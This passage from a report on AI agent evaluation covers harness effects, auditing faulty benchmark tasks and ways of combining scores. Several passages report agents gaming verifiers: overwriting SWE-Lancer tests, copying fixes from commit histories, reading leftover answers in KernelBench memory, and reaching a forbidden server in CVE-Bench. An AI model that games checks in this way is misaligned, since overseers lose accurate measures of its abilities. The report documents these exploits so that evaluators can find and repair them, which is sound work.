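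An agent can also get the same score with two harnesses but different results on individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source harness, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. When Nadgir and colleagues counted a task as solved if any harness had solved it, both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 reached 100%.

Part of this gain may come from having more attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 10.3% of tasks in Claude Code and 17.9% in each of its other two harnesses. If those failures were independent, it would fail a task in all three harnesses only 0.3% of the time (0.103 × 0.179 × 0.179), or on about 0.1 of the 39 tasks. Independence is unrealistic because some tasks are harder than others, but even partly independent attempts would help a lot. A fair test would compare one attempt in each of three harnesses with three attempts in one harness.

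The combined score also depends on hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand which harness would solve which task. For a more realistic test, Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and then tried it on others. This raised the share of fully completed tasks by only about 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points compared with using a single harness for all models. Someone deploying an agent should therefore expect much less than the combined score suggests.

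Hindsight is less of a problem when an evaluation is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. An attacker can try several harnesses and keep whatever works, at least when failed attempts require few resources and are hard to detect. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability should therefore report the combined score as well as the average. They should also give the model extra attempts in its best harness, in case repeated attempts help as much as switching harnesses.

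The harnesses changed how the models worked, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. Claude Opus 4.5 took its answer from an image of a chart in 3% of runs with Claude Code and 62% with CORE-Agent. Across all the models, agents that found and fixed the fault in a paper's code succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that rewrote the code from scratch. Agents fixed the code directly in 82% of runs with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent.

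Records of failed attempts can show whether a limit is in the model. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures: 17 were timeouts and six came from software that wouldn't install. Another 18 were wrong calculations or choices of the wrong figure, which are better evidence of a limit in the model, though 14 of those happened in CORE-Agent. An evaluator should rerun timeouts with more time and fix broken tools before counting either kind of failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability. If the model still fails, the report should name the harnesses, limits and number of attempts, because the evidence covers only those conditions.

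## Finding broken, leaked and saturated tasks

A faithful adapter reproduces a benchmark's mistakes, so an evaluator also has to check the tasks. Six kinds of fault cause most of the problems, and they distort scores in different ways.

| Fault | Effect on scores | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects a correct solution | Too low | Agents with different, sensible solutions all fail the same test |
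| The verifier accepts a wrong solution | Too high | Weak agents pass, and transcripts show that they skipped part of the work |
| Nobody could do the task | Too low | Every agent fails, often by stalling at the same point |
| The model saw the answer in training | Too high | The agent uses names or details that it had no way to work out |
| An agent can exploit the verifier | Too high, especially for strong agents | The agent edits the tests or hunts for the answer |
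| The task is too easy | Differences between agents disappear | Nearly every agent passes quickly |

Tests that reject correct solutions are common in tasks from real software projects, because the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails immediately, and the scores make the task look difficult. In another benchmark, Shi and colleagues found a task on which 14 attempts, by five combinations of model and harness, produced identical failure output.

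A task's official answer is sometimes wrong. On several tasks in AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, all 16 combinations of model and harness gave the same answer and the verifier rejected it. Reviewers found that the agents were right. Models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is a reason to check the official answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, has the opposite fault. An agent should refuse some of its requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the verifier passes any attempt that leaves the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent using GPT-4o.

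A task can be impossible from the start or become impossible later. Harbor's adapter for MMAU, a test of audio understanding, gave agents text transcripts instead of the recordings, so they couldn't judge a speaker's emotion. In OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the websites they relied on changed.

Leaks often show up when a model solves tasks it shouldn't be able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the real fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash needed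 only a task's identifier. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the benchmark, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

An agent may also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. In SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, the tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite them without the password. It could score 100% by replacing them with a test that always passes. This doesn't show that published scores were too high, but stronger agents are more likely to find such flaws.

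Faults that lower scores are probably the most serious when an evaluator is trying to rule out a high-stakes ability, because they can make a dangerous agent look safe.

### How Harbor-Index went from 6,627 tasks to 82

Shi and colleagues started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every task three times in Terminus-2 and three times in their own company's harness, for a total of 18 attempts per task. The researchers kept the 1,311 tasks that were solved in at most six of the 18 attempts (33%).

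Gemini 3 Flash then audited these tasks. It was given the instruction, tests, reference solution and results for each one, and had to read two to four transcripts. It checked whether the tests matched the instruction, and whether the difficulty came from the work itself or from details such as an unstated column order. Only 307 tasks passed. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated the audit on 74 tasks and reached the same decision as Gemini on 69. Gemini rejected the other five, but Opus accepted them. Opus accepted 21 tasks in all, so the cheaper auditor may have rejected about a quarter of the good ones. That hardly matters with thousands of coding tasks to choose from, but it would be a serious loss with a few dozen commissioned biology tasks.

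Next, 14 people with relevant experience reviewed the remaining tasks, with at least one senior or two junior reviewers on each. More than 110 tasks passed, and a panel of three senior reviewers chose 100 of them for quality, difficulty, variety and how informative they were about the models. At least two senior reviewers then checked each of the 100 again for false passes and false failures. They repaired what they could, reran the models, and repeated the process until the set stopped changing. They dropped 18 tasks that were still broken or had become too easy, which left 82.

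The reviewers found faults in benchmarks including GAIA2, SWE-bench Pro and CRustBench. GAIA2 was missing events, which made every attempt time out. One agent continued for 270 steps and 36 hours while receiving only an empty list of notifications. A SWE-bench Pro task checks for specific labels in a web page's code and specific wording in log messages, but the instruction mentions neither. In CRustBench, agents translate C programs into Rust. The verifier accepts only one fixed interface, so it rejects a correct and memory-safe translation that declares its functions differently.

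The GAIA2 fault came from the adapter, so the original benchmark may be fine. The other two faults seem to come from the benchmarks themselves. An evaluator should find out whether a fault is in the adapter or the benchmark before repairing anything, because a fault in the benchmark also affects everyone else's scores.

### Why hard tasks are more often faulty

Suppose a pool has 1,000 tasks. Fifty are faulty and impossible to solve, 100 are hard but solvable, and current models usually solve the other 850. A filter that keeps only the tasks models usually fail will leave 150 tasks, and the faulty share will rise from 5% to a third.

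The share of impossible tasks rises again as models improve. If a new model solves 60 of the 100 hard tasks, 90 unsolved tasks remain and 50 of them (56%) are impossible. An audit can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the tasks. Tasks that accept wrong solutions look easy, so filtering removes most of them from the candidates, but they stay in the full benchmark and inflate its scores.

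OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138, or 59.4%. Of these, 49 had tests that required particular implementation details, 26 had tests for features that the description didn't mention, and seven had other problems. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble solving. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark is 82/500, or 16.4%.

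Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the Harbor-Index candidates as broken, which happens to match the share in the invented example. But Gemini 3 Flash had already removed about three-quarters of the 1,311 difficult tasks, presumably many of them for similar faults, so the share of broken tasks among all 1,311 was probably higher.

### The bias against the filtering models

Choosing tasks that particular models fail also makes later comparisons with those models unfair. Suppose models A and B each solve half of 100 tasks, and which tasks A solves is unrelated to which ones B solves. An evaluator who keeps only the 50 tasks that A failed will record 0% for A and about 50% for B, although they are equally good. In practice the gap would be smaller, because A would solve some of those tasks on a second try and different models tend to fail many of the same tasks.

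Harbor-Index spreads this bias over three models, but not necessarily evenly, because the limit applies to all 18 attempts combined. A task would qualify even if GPT-5.4 solved it in all six of its attempts, as long as the other two models never did. Only one of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is in the published Harbor-Index results, and selection may partly explain why it scores lower than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The bias may also affect those two models, because they probably share some weaknesses with the older GPT and Claude models used for filtering.

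An evaluator can reduce the bias by filtering with models that won't be in the final comparison, or by choosing tasks according to how long they take people. Running agents on a random sample of the unfiltered pool is also useful, because someone who sees only the filtered scores might conclude that agents can do very little, when the evaluator has already removed the tasks they do well.

### What other audits found

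Zhu and colleagues assessed benchmarks against the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task validity (an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (a pass means the agent really succeeded) and reporting. Its items include whether agents could reach the correct answers and whether the evaluator clears everything left over from earlier tasks. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, left correct results in the chip's memory, where agents could read them.

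The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. These counts don't show how many tasks were faulty or how much the problems affected scores. The problems in WebArena raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, whereas weak tests in KernelBench raised them by about 31 points.

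The checklist was most useful on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns something from the delay. The verifier checked only for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so agents could pass without causing a pause, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents passed another kind of attack every time, which led the researchers to discover that they could contact a forbidden server directly, without attacking the website. Both faults could have caused a false alarm about agents' ability to hack websites.

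Newer benchmarks can have broken tasks too, as SWE-bench Pro shows. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 random tasks, based at least partly on analysis by Claude. The most common problem was lenient tests. One task required letting people register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. Another task required a wrong answer because its tests preserved a bug that the developers later fixed.

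OpenAI eventually withdrew its recommendation after its own audit. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decisions, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Human engineers, five per task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true figure could be higher because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so automated auditors may be worse at noticing missing tests.

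By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests probably explain some of these passes, and models may have guessed or memorized the details that strict tests required. An evaluator therefore can't correct for broken tasks by treating 70% as the maximum score.

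Tasks written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, which the website systems-analysis.ru breaks down as 135 problems corrected and 12 removed out of the original 350.

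These figures have different denominators, which makes it hard to rank the benchmarks by quality.

| Benchmark | What the auditors examined | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which o3 didn't solve consistently | At least 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks with an automated filter, 286 of them in depth | About 30% of the 731, as an estimate |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |
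| OSWorld, Chrome section | 46 tasks | 13 tasks (28%) |
| Harbor-Index candidates | Hard tasks that had passed an automated audit | About a third |

### Tasks that have become too easy

In the Harbor study, 13 of the 54 benchmarks were largely saturated, and 22% of the individual tasks had an average score of at least 90% across all models and harnesses. That average includes the small GPT-5 nano, so the share of easy tasks is probably higher for leading models.

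Saturation can make a benchmark easier to audit, because strong agents get far enough through the tasks to expose their faults. Nadgir and colleagues found 15 errors and 20 tasks with shortcuts in the 45-task CORE-Bench Hard. Most of these would have been hard to spot when agents were still failing early in the tasks. Typically, a shortcut let an agent read a result from a file that came with the paper's code instead of rerunning the code. The corrected version has 29 of the original tasks and ten new ones, but the best agent got a perfect score on it, so removing the shortcuts didn't make the benchmark hard again.

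Nadgir and colleagues tested whether leading agents had done well on CORE-Bench because developers had tuned them to it. They used 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench doesn't cover, such as physics and engineering. The best agents scored near the maximum on these too, which suggests that their ability is fairly general. However, a perfect score on 19 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

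A saturated benchmark can still reveal other differences between agents, such as cost and consistency. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on one such benchmark, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

### An audit procedure

Few evaluators can afford to have several experts read every inherited task, so the cheap checks should come first.

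1. Run the reference solution several times. It should pass every time. Repeat this before each new round of testing, since tasks can break with age. The verdict on one task in SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, depends on the current year.

2. Run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. Then try one that submits every possible answer and one that tries to change the tests. A language model can suggest further attacks on the verifier. In *Veritas* (2026), one model looks for weaknesses in the verifier's code and a second tries to refute each finding. A weakness counts as confirmed only if somebody has run an example that gets the wrong verdict. One of the faulty verifiers didn't penalise wrongly listed genes, so an agent could add as many as it liked.

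3. Read a sample of transcripts, including successes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 recorded failures, which can show how often verifiers reject good work but not how often they accept bad work. Correcting only the failures also means that every correction raises the scores. A random sample of 29 transcripts gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of them. The evaluator should also read attempts at tasks that every agent fails, and at tasks where weak agents do better than strong ones.

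4. Ask a second expert to attempt each suspicious task from the instruction alone, and to judge the verifier before seeing anyone else's opinion. This is the expensive step. OpenAI's review of 286 tasks by five engineers each required 1,430 separate reviews. Automated audits can shorten the list, but *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which presents one such tool, warns that the tool's confidence scores aren't calibrated probabilities and that experts still have to decide.

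5. Repair the task or remove it. Adding a missing requirement to the instruction is often enough. After a repair, repeat the earlier checks, because the task may have become too easy or acquired a new loophole. If experts can't agree on what a correct answer would be, remove the task. It is best to write the rules for removal before looking at which models would benefit, especially if the evaluator also makes one of the models.

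6. Publish a change log with a version number, the reason for each change, and the models' scores before and after. Readers need this because scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. For private or hazardous tasks, the log can give a code name and the type of fault without revealing the question. It should also list known problems that remain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does this by going through the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for its own benchmark and naming the lack of a human baseline as the main gap.

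## Combining component scores

After auditing the tasks and running the agents, an evaluator has a score for each agent on each component. Many readers want a single number for each agent instead. Every way of calculating that number favours some components over others, and this can decide which agent ranks first.

Suppose agents A and B attempt three components.

| Component | Tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
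|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 500 | 80% | 70% |
| Cyber | 40 | 30% | 45% |
| Biology | 100 | 50% | 55% |

The average of the three percentages is 53.3% for A and 56.7% for B, so B leads. But A leads if all 640 tasks are pooled, because it solved 400 + 12 + 50 = 462 of them (72.2%) and B solved 350 + 18 + 55 = 423 (66.1%).

Neither average is neutral. Pooling gives software 78% of the weight because that benchmark has the most tasks. Averaging over benchmarks gives each one equal weight, but what counts as one benchmark often depends on how its makers happened to publish it. If the software tasks had come out as two benchmarks of 250 tasks each, with the same success rates on both, A and B would tie at 60%.

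The averages also differ in precision. If every attempt is independent, B's lead of 3.3 points has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. A's lead of 6.1 points under pooling has a standard error of 2.5. Pooling is more precise here mainly because the result is mostly a software score, and software is the one field with plenty of tasks. That precision doesn't help an evaluator worried about cyberattacks, who needs to measure a different ability.

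Published indexes involve the same kind of decision. In version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gave 30% of the weight to agent tasks, 30% to general ability, 20% to coding and 20% to scientific reasoning. Among the agent tasks, AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, got 15% and AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, got 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 points. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and Astra on AutomationBench-AA, so moving enough weight from AA-Briefcase to AutomationBench-AA would have put Astra ahead.

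It is best to choose the weights before seeing any results, and to give a reason for each one. The evaluator can then recalculate the total under a few other reasonable weightings. If A and B swap places, as they do here, the results don't support a claim that either is better overall. A broad average also dilutes the score for a single dangerous ability, whatever the weights.

Another option is to publish every component score and let readers apply their own weights, but developers then learn more about a hidden test set, which makes it easier to overfit. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, simulated an attacker who submits thousands of systems that each send questions at random to one of two language models, then combines the systems according to the feedback. When the leaderboard gave task-level results for any system that no other system beat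 on every task, the attacker's final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard reported only new records in the total score.

The attack took between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, depending on the benchmark. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Someone testing for high-stakes abilities will usually test each model once or twice, so publishing component scores still seems right. A public leaderboard with private questions should limit submissions or replace its questions from time to time.

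### Putting scores on a common scale

Percentages from different benchmarks often don't mean the same thing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, while on most agent tasks it earns nothing. An evaluator can correct for this by rescaling each score:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the expected score from random guessing, and the ceiling is the best possible score. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 20%.

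Rescaling also changes the weights. If the biology component in the example used four-option questions, A's 50% would become 33.3% and B's 55% would become 40%. The gap on biology would grow from 5 points to 6.7, and B's lead in the average over benchmarks would grow from 3.3 points to 3.9.

The ceiling is harder to set than the floor, because faulty tasks can make a score of 100% impossible. As with SWE-bench Pro, removing those tasks is more reliable than lowering the ceiling.

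Some metrics, such as the Elo ratings produced by comparing agents in pairs, have no floor or ceiling. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of its index because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Other evaluators convert every component to z-scores by subtracting the average across agents and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose three agents score 20%, 40% and 60% on one component and 96%, 97% and 98% on another. Their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 on both. The one-point differences on the second component, which is saturated, may be pure noise, but they count as much as the 20-point differences on the first.

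Z-scores and Elo ratings also depend on which agents are included, so adding an agent can change the scores of existing ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) re-anchored the Elo scales of two components to make the ratings more stable as it adds models. For a composite that people will use for years, fixed limits are probably better than anything calculated from the current set of agents.

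Even a single benchmark can have several metrics. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA with partial credit, but completed every objective without violating a guardrail on only 41.6% of tasks. For cyberattacks, the completion rate is probably the better metric.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Ranking the agents on each component avoids the problem of scale. One method, the Borda count, gives an agent one point on each component for every agent ranked below it. If A and B are the only agents and A ranks above B on three of five components, A wins by 3 points to 2.

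The evaluator then adds agent C. The order becomes A, B, C on the three components where A was ahead, and B, C, A on the other two. With three agents, the points are 2, 1 and 0.

| Order | Components | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now leads by 7 to 6, although A and B are in the same order as before on every component. C did worse than B on every component, but it finished between B and A on two of them, which doubled B's lead over A there. B's developer could therefore gain by entering a weaker version of B.

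This happens with real models too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on world history questions by combining their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

The Borda count isn't unusually bad in this respect. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted by treating components as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three components, no method of turning the component rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

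- The method works for any set of component rankings.
- A model that ranks above another on every component also ranks above it overall.
- No single component settles every comparison by itself.
- The overall order of two models depends only on the order of those two on each component.

The Borda count violates the last condition. Pairwise majority, which compares models two at a time and favors the one that wins on more components, meets it but may not produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found such a case on formal logic questions, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and answer length.

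Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use ranks. It doesn't apply to an average of raw scores, because adding agent C doesn't change the averages of agents A and B. However, averaging requires deciding how much a point on one component is worth on another.

Zhang and Hardt measured how stable real benchmarks are, including those that use averages. They defined diversity as how much the component rankings disagree, and sensitivity as how far the overall ranking could move after changes that should be irrelevant. For rank-based benchmarks, they added weaker models. For averages, they calculated what would happen if random labels replaced some of a component's correct answers. This shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on the component, which has the same effect as lowering the component's weight.

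More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 or 0.77 for benchmarks that use averages and 0.61 or 0.50 for rank-based ones, depending on how Zhang and Hardt measured movement in the ranking. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common-sense questions, was among the most diverse and the most sensitive. Changing the weights of its components could move one of its 100 models by about 45 places, even if no component lost more than half its weight.

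These are worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt searched for the changes that would disturb the ranking most. Their measure of diversity also includes noise, so components that ranked models at random would score highest on it. Still, the components of a composite that covers many fields will usually rank models differently, so the overall ranking is likely to depend a lot on the weights.

*Beyond Arrow* responds to this line of work. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real rankings are less varied than that. Gordienko and colleagues describe patterns under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent order. In one of them, called single-peaked, the models can be lined up so that, on every component, performance falls steadily on either side of the best model. The example with A, B and C fits this pattern if the models are lined up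 in that order. A beats B on three of the five components, A beats C on three, and B beats C on all five, so pairwise majority ranks A ahead of B whether or not C is included.

Pairwise majority is also consistent if no two components disagree about more than one pair of models, or if every set of models contains a smaller group that each component ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. The second condition and the single-peaked one are sufficient only when the number of components is odd.

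Gordienko and colleagues tested how common such patterns are on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, using metrics rather than benchmarks as the voters. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was always consistent when the voters were three versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they were one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. A composite of coding, biology and cyber tasks may behave more like this mixed case. Most of the tests compared only three to five models, and the patterns became rarer as the number of models grew.

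If the majority preferences form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems. Forty gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner and 18 gave a shortlist.

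The main objection to using ranks for high-stakes abilities is that they discard the size of the differences between scores. An agent whose cyber score rises from 10% to 60% might move up only one place, or not at all if it was already first.

### Estimating a latent ability

Averaging or ranking scores requires every agent to have attempted every component, or some way to fill in the missing scores. Latent-ability models avoid this requirement by treating ability as a hidden quantity that explains an agent's scores on whichever benchmarks it has attempted. The approach comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams.

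Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly the score rises with ability. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. A model with an ability of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% and 59%, respectively.

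Benchmarks can be put on one scale when some models have attempted more than one of them. Suppose an old model attempted only an easy benchmark, a new model attempted only a hard one, and each scored 50%. A model released between them attempted both, scoring 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the middle model's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard benchmark's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder, and the new model is 20 points more able than the old one, even though the two models share no benchmark.

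This conclusion depends on the middle model. If it had seen some answers to the easy benchmark and would otherwise have scored 50% there, the benchmarks would be only 10 points apart, and so would the old and new models. Epoch AI has many models that connect its benchmarks, so any one bad score matters less. But the data are sparse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 80% of the possible scores were missing.

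Two scales can't be joined reliably when they have too little overlap. The online reference note *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. Few results connect the private benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, and reports a 90% interval for each ability. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes are weak evidence about ability. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two have no interval, and every other model's interval is for its position relative to them.

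A point on this scale has no meaning by itself, but it can be related to benchmark scores. For a model scoring near 50%, one extra point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. The scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this doesn't mean a model's usefulness or danger increases linearly with its score.

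The method's biggest assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. This assumption works fairly well for predicting scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that the predictions explained 71% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But the errors had a pattern. Some Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a benchmark that involves interpreting images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

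This assumption is a serious problem for detecting high-stakes abilities. Epoch AI's model estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. If a developer trained a model specifically for cyberattacks, the fit would treat much of its high cyber score as noise, and its ECI might barely rise. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. According to its *Overview*, it also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics. An evaluator with enough overlapping results could build one for cyberattacks.

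Missing scores cause bias when the reason they are missing is related to the result. For example, developers may publish only the scores that make a model look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards that publish every result. If every model so far scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the data can't show whether it is slightly too hard for them or far too hard, and the method probably overstates its difficulty.

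Latent-ability models still require a weighting decision. The ECI uses one overall percentage per benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence, as it does in a simple average.

The method is most useful for tracking progress over a longer period than any single benchmark lasts. In simulations in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it could usually detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. In the real data, progress among leading models was 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just under the threshold of 2 needed to count as a detection.

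### Using human time as the measure of difficulty

METR also uses a logistic curve to calculate its time horizon, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. The result is in minutes or hours, which most readers find easier to interpret than index points.

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025, using three sets of tasks combined. HCAST contributed software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The third set, very short software tasks that people finish in seconds, made it possible to measure older models that fail at almost everything longer.

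To time a task, METR has skilled people attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours. METR relies on estimates for tasks without timed attempts. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes some hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who succeed tend to be the faster ones.

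Many of METR's tasks are close variants of each other, so METR groups them into families. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, which gives a family of 16 tasks a total weight of 4 instead of 16. This is a compromise between averaging over tasks and averaging over benchmarks. If software, cyber and biology were treated as families in the comparison of agents A and B, A would score 64.1% and B 62.0% under the same rule.

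METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the agent should succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes. The four hours are a skilled person's working time, not how long the agent runs.

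The suite is weakest in its long tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or longer. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If the estimates for the other 26 are twice the true times, an agent's horizon in that range could be up to twice as long as it should be. And when an agent succeeds at nearly everything, there are hardly any failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, which matters most for the newest agents.

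The time horizon and the ECI rank models in largely the same order. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a relationship between ability and time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then tested it on the rest. Ability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. This is reassuring, but two measures that both rise with each generation of models would be strongly correlated even if they tested rather different abilities.

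### When the components change

Replacing saturated components can change the score of a model that hasn't changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index and 53 on version 4.3. A reader who missed the version change might think Astra had got worse.

The new components were harder. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a saturated set of science questions, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. GDP.pdf tests reasoning about long documents, and Astra had the top score with only 33.2%. Version 4.3 added a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a terminal, and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA.

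Models' scores didn't all fall by the same amount, so adding 8 points to every new score won't convert it to the old scale. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol within one point of Claude Fable 5, but on version 4.3 Fable 5 led 50 to 47. Astra's lead over Sol was 4 points on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3. Astra scored 19.2 points more than Sol on the new Terminal-Bench, which has a 10% weight, so that component accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

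The cleanest solution is to rescore every model. Artificial Analysis (2026) did this in August after changing the models that grade answers, and moved all its published results to version 4.1.1. Most models' scores changed by less than a point.

If rescoring everything costs too much, an evaluator can link the versions by running a few shared models on both. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on the old version and 28, 40 and 52 on the new one. The conversion is

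new score = 1.2 × old score − 20

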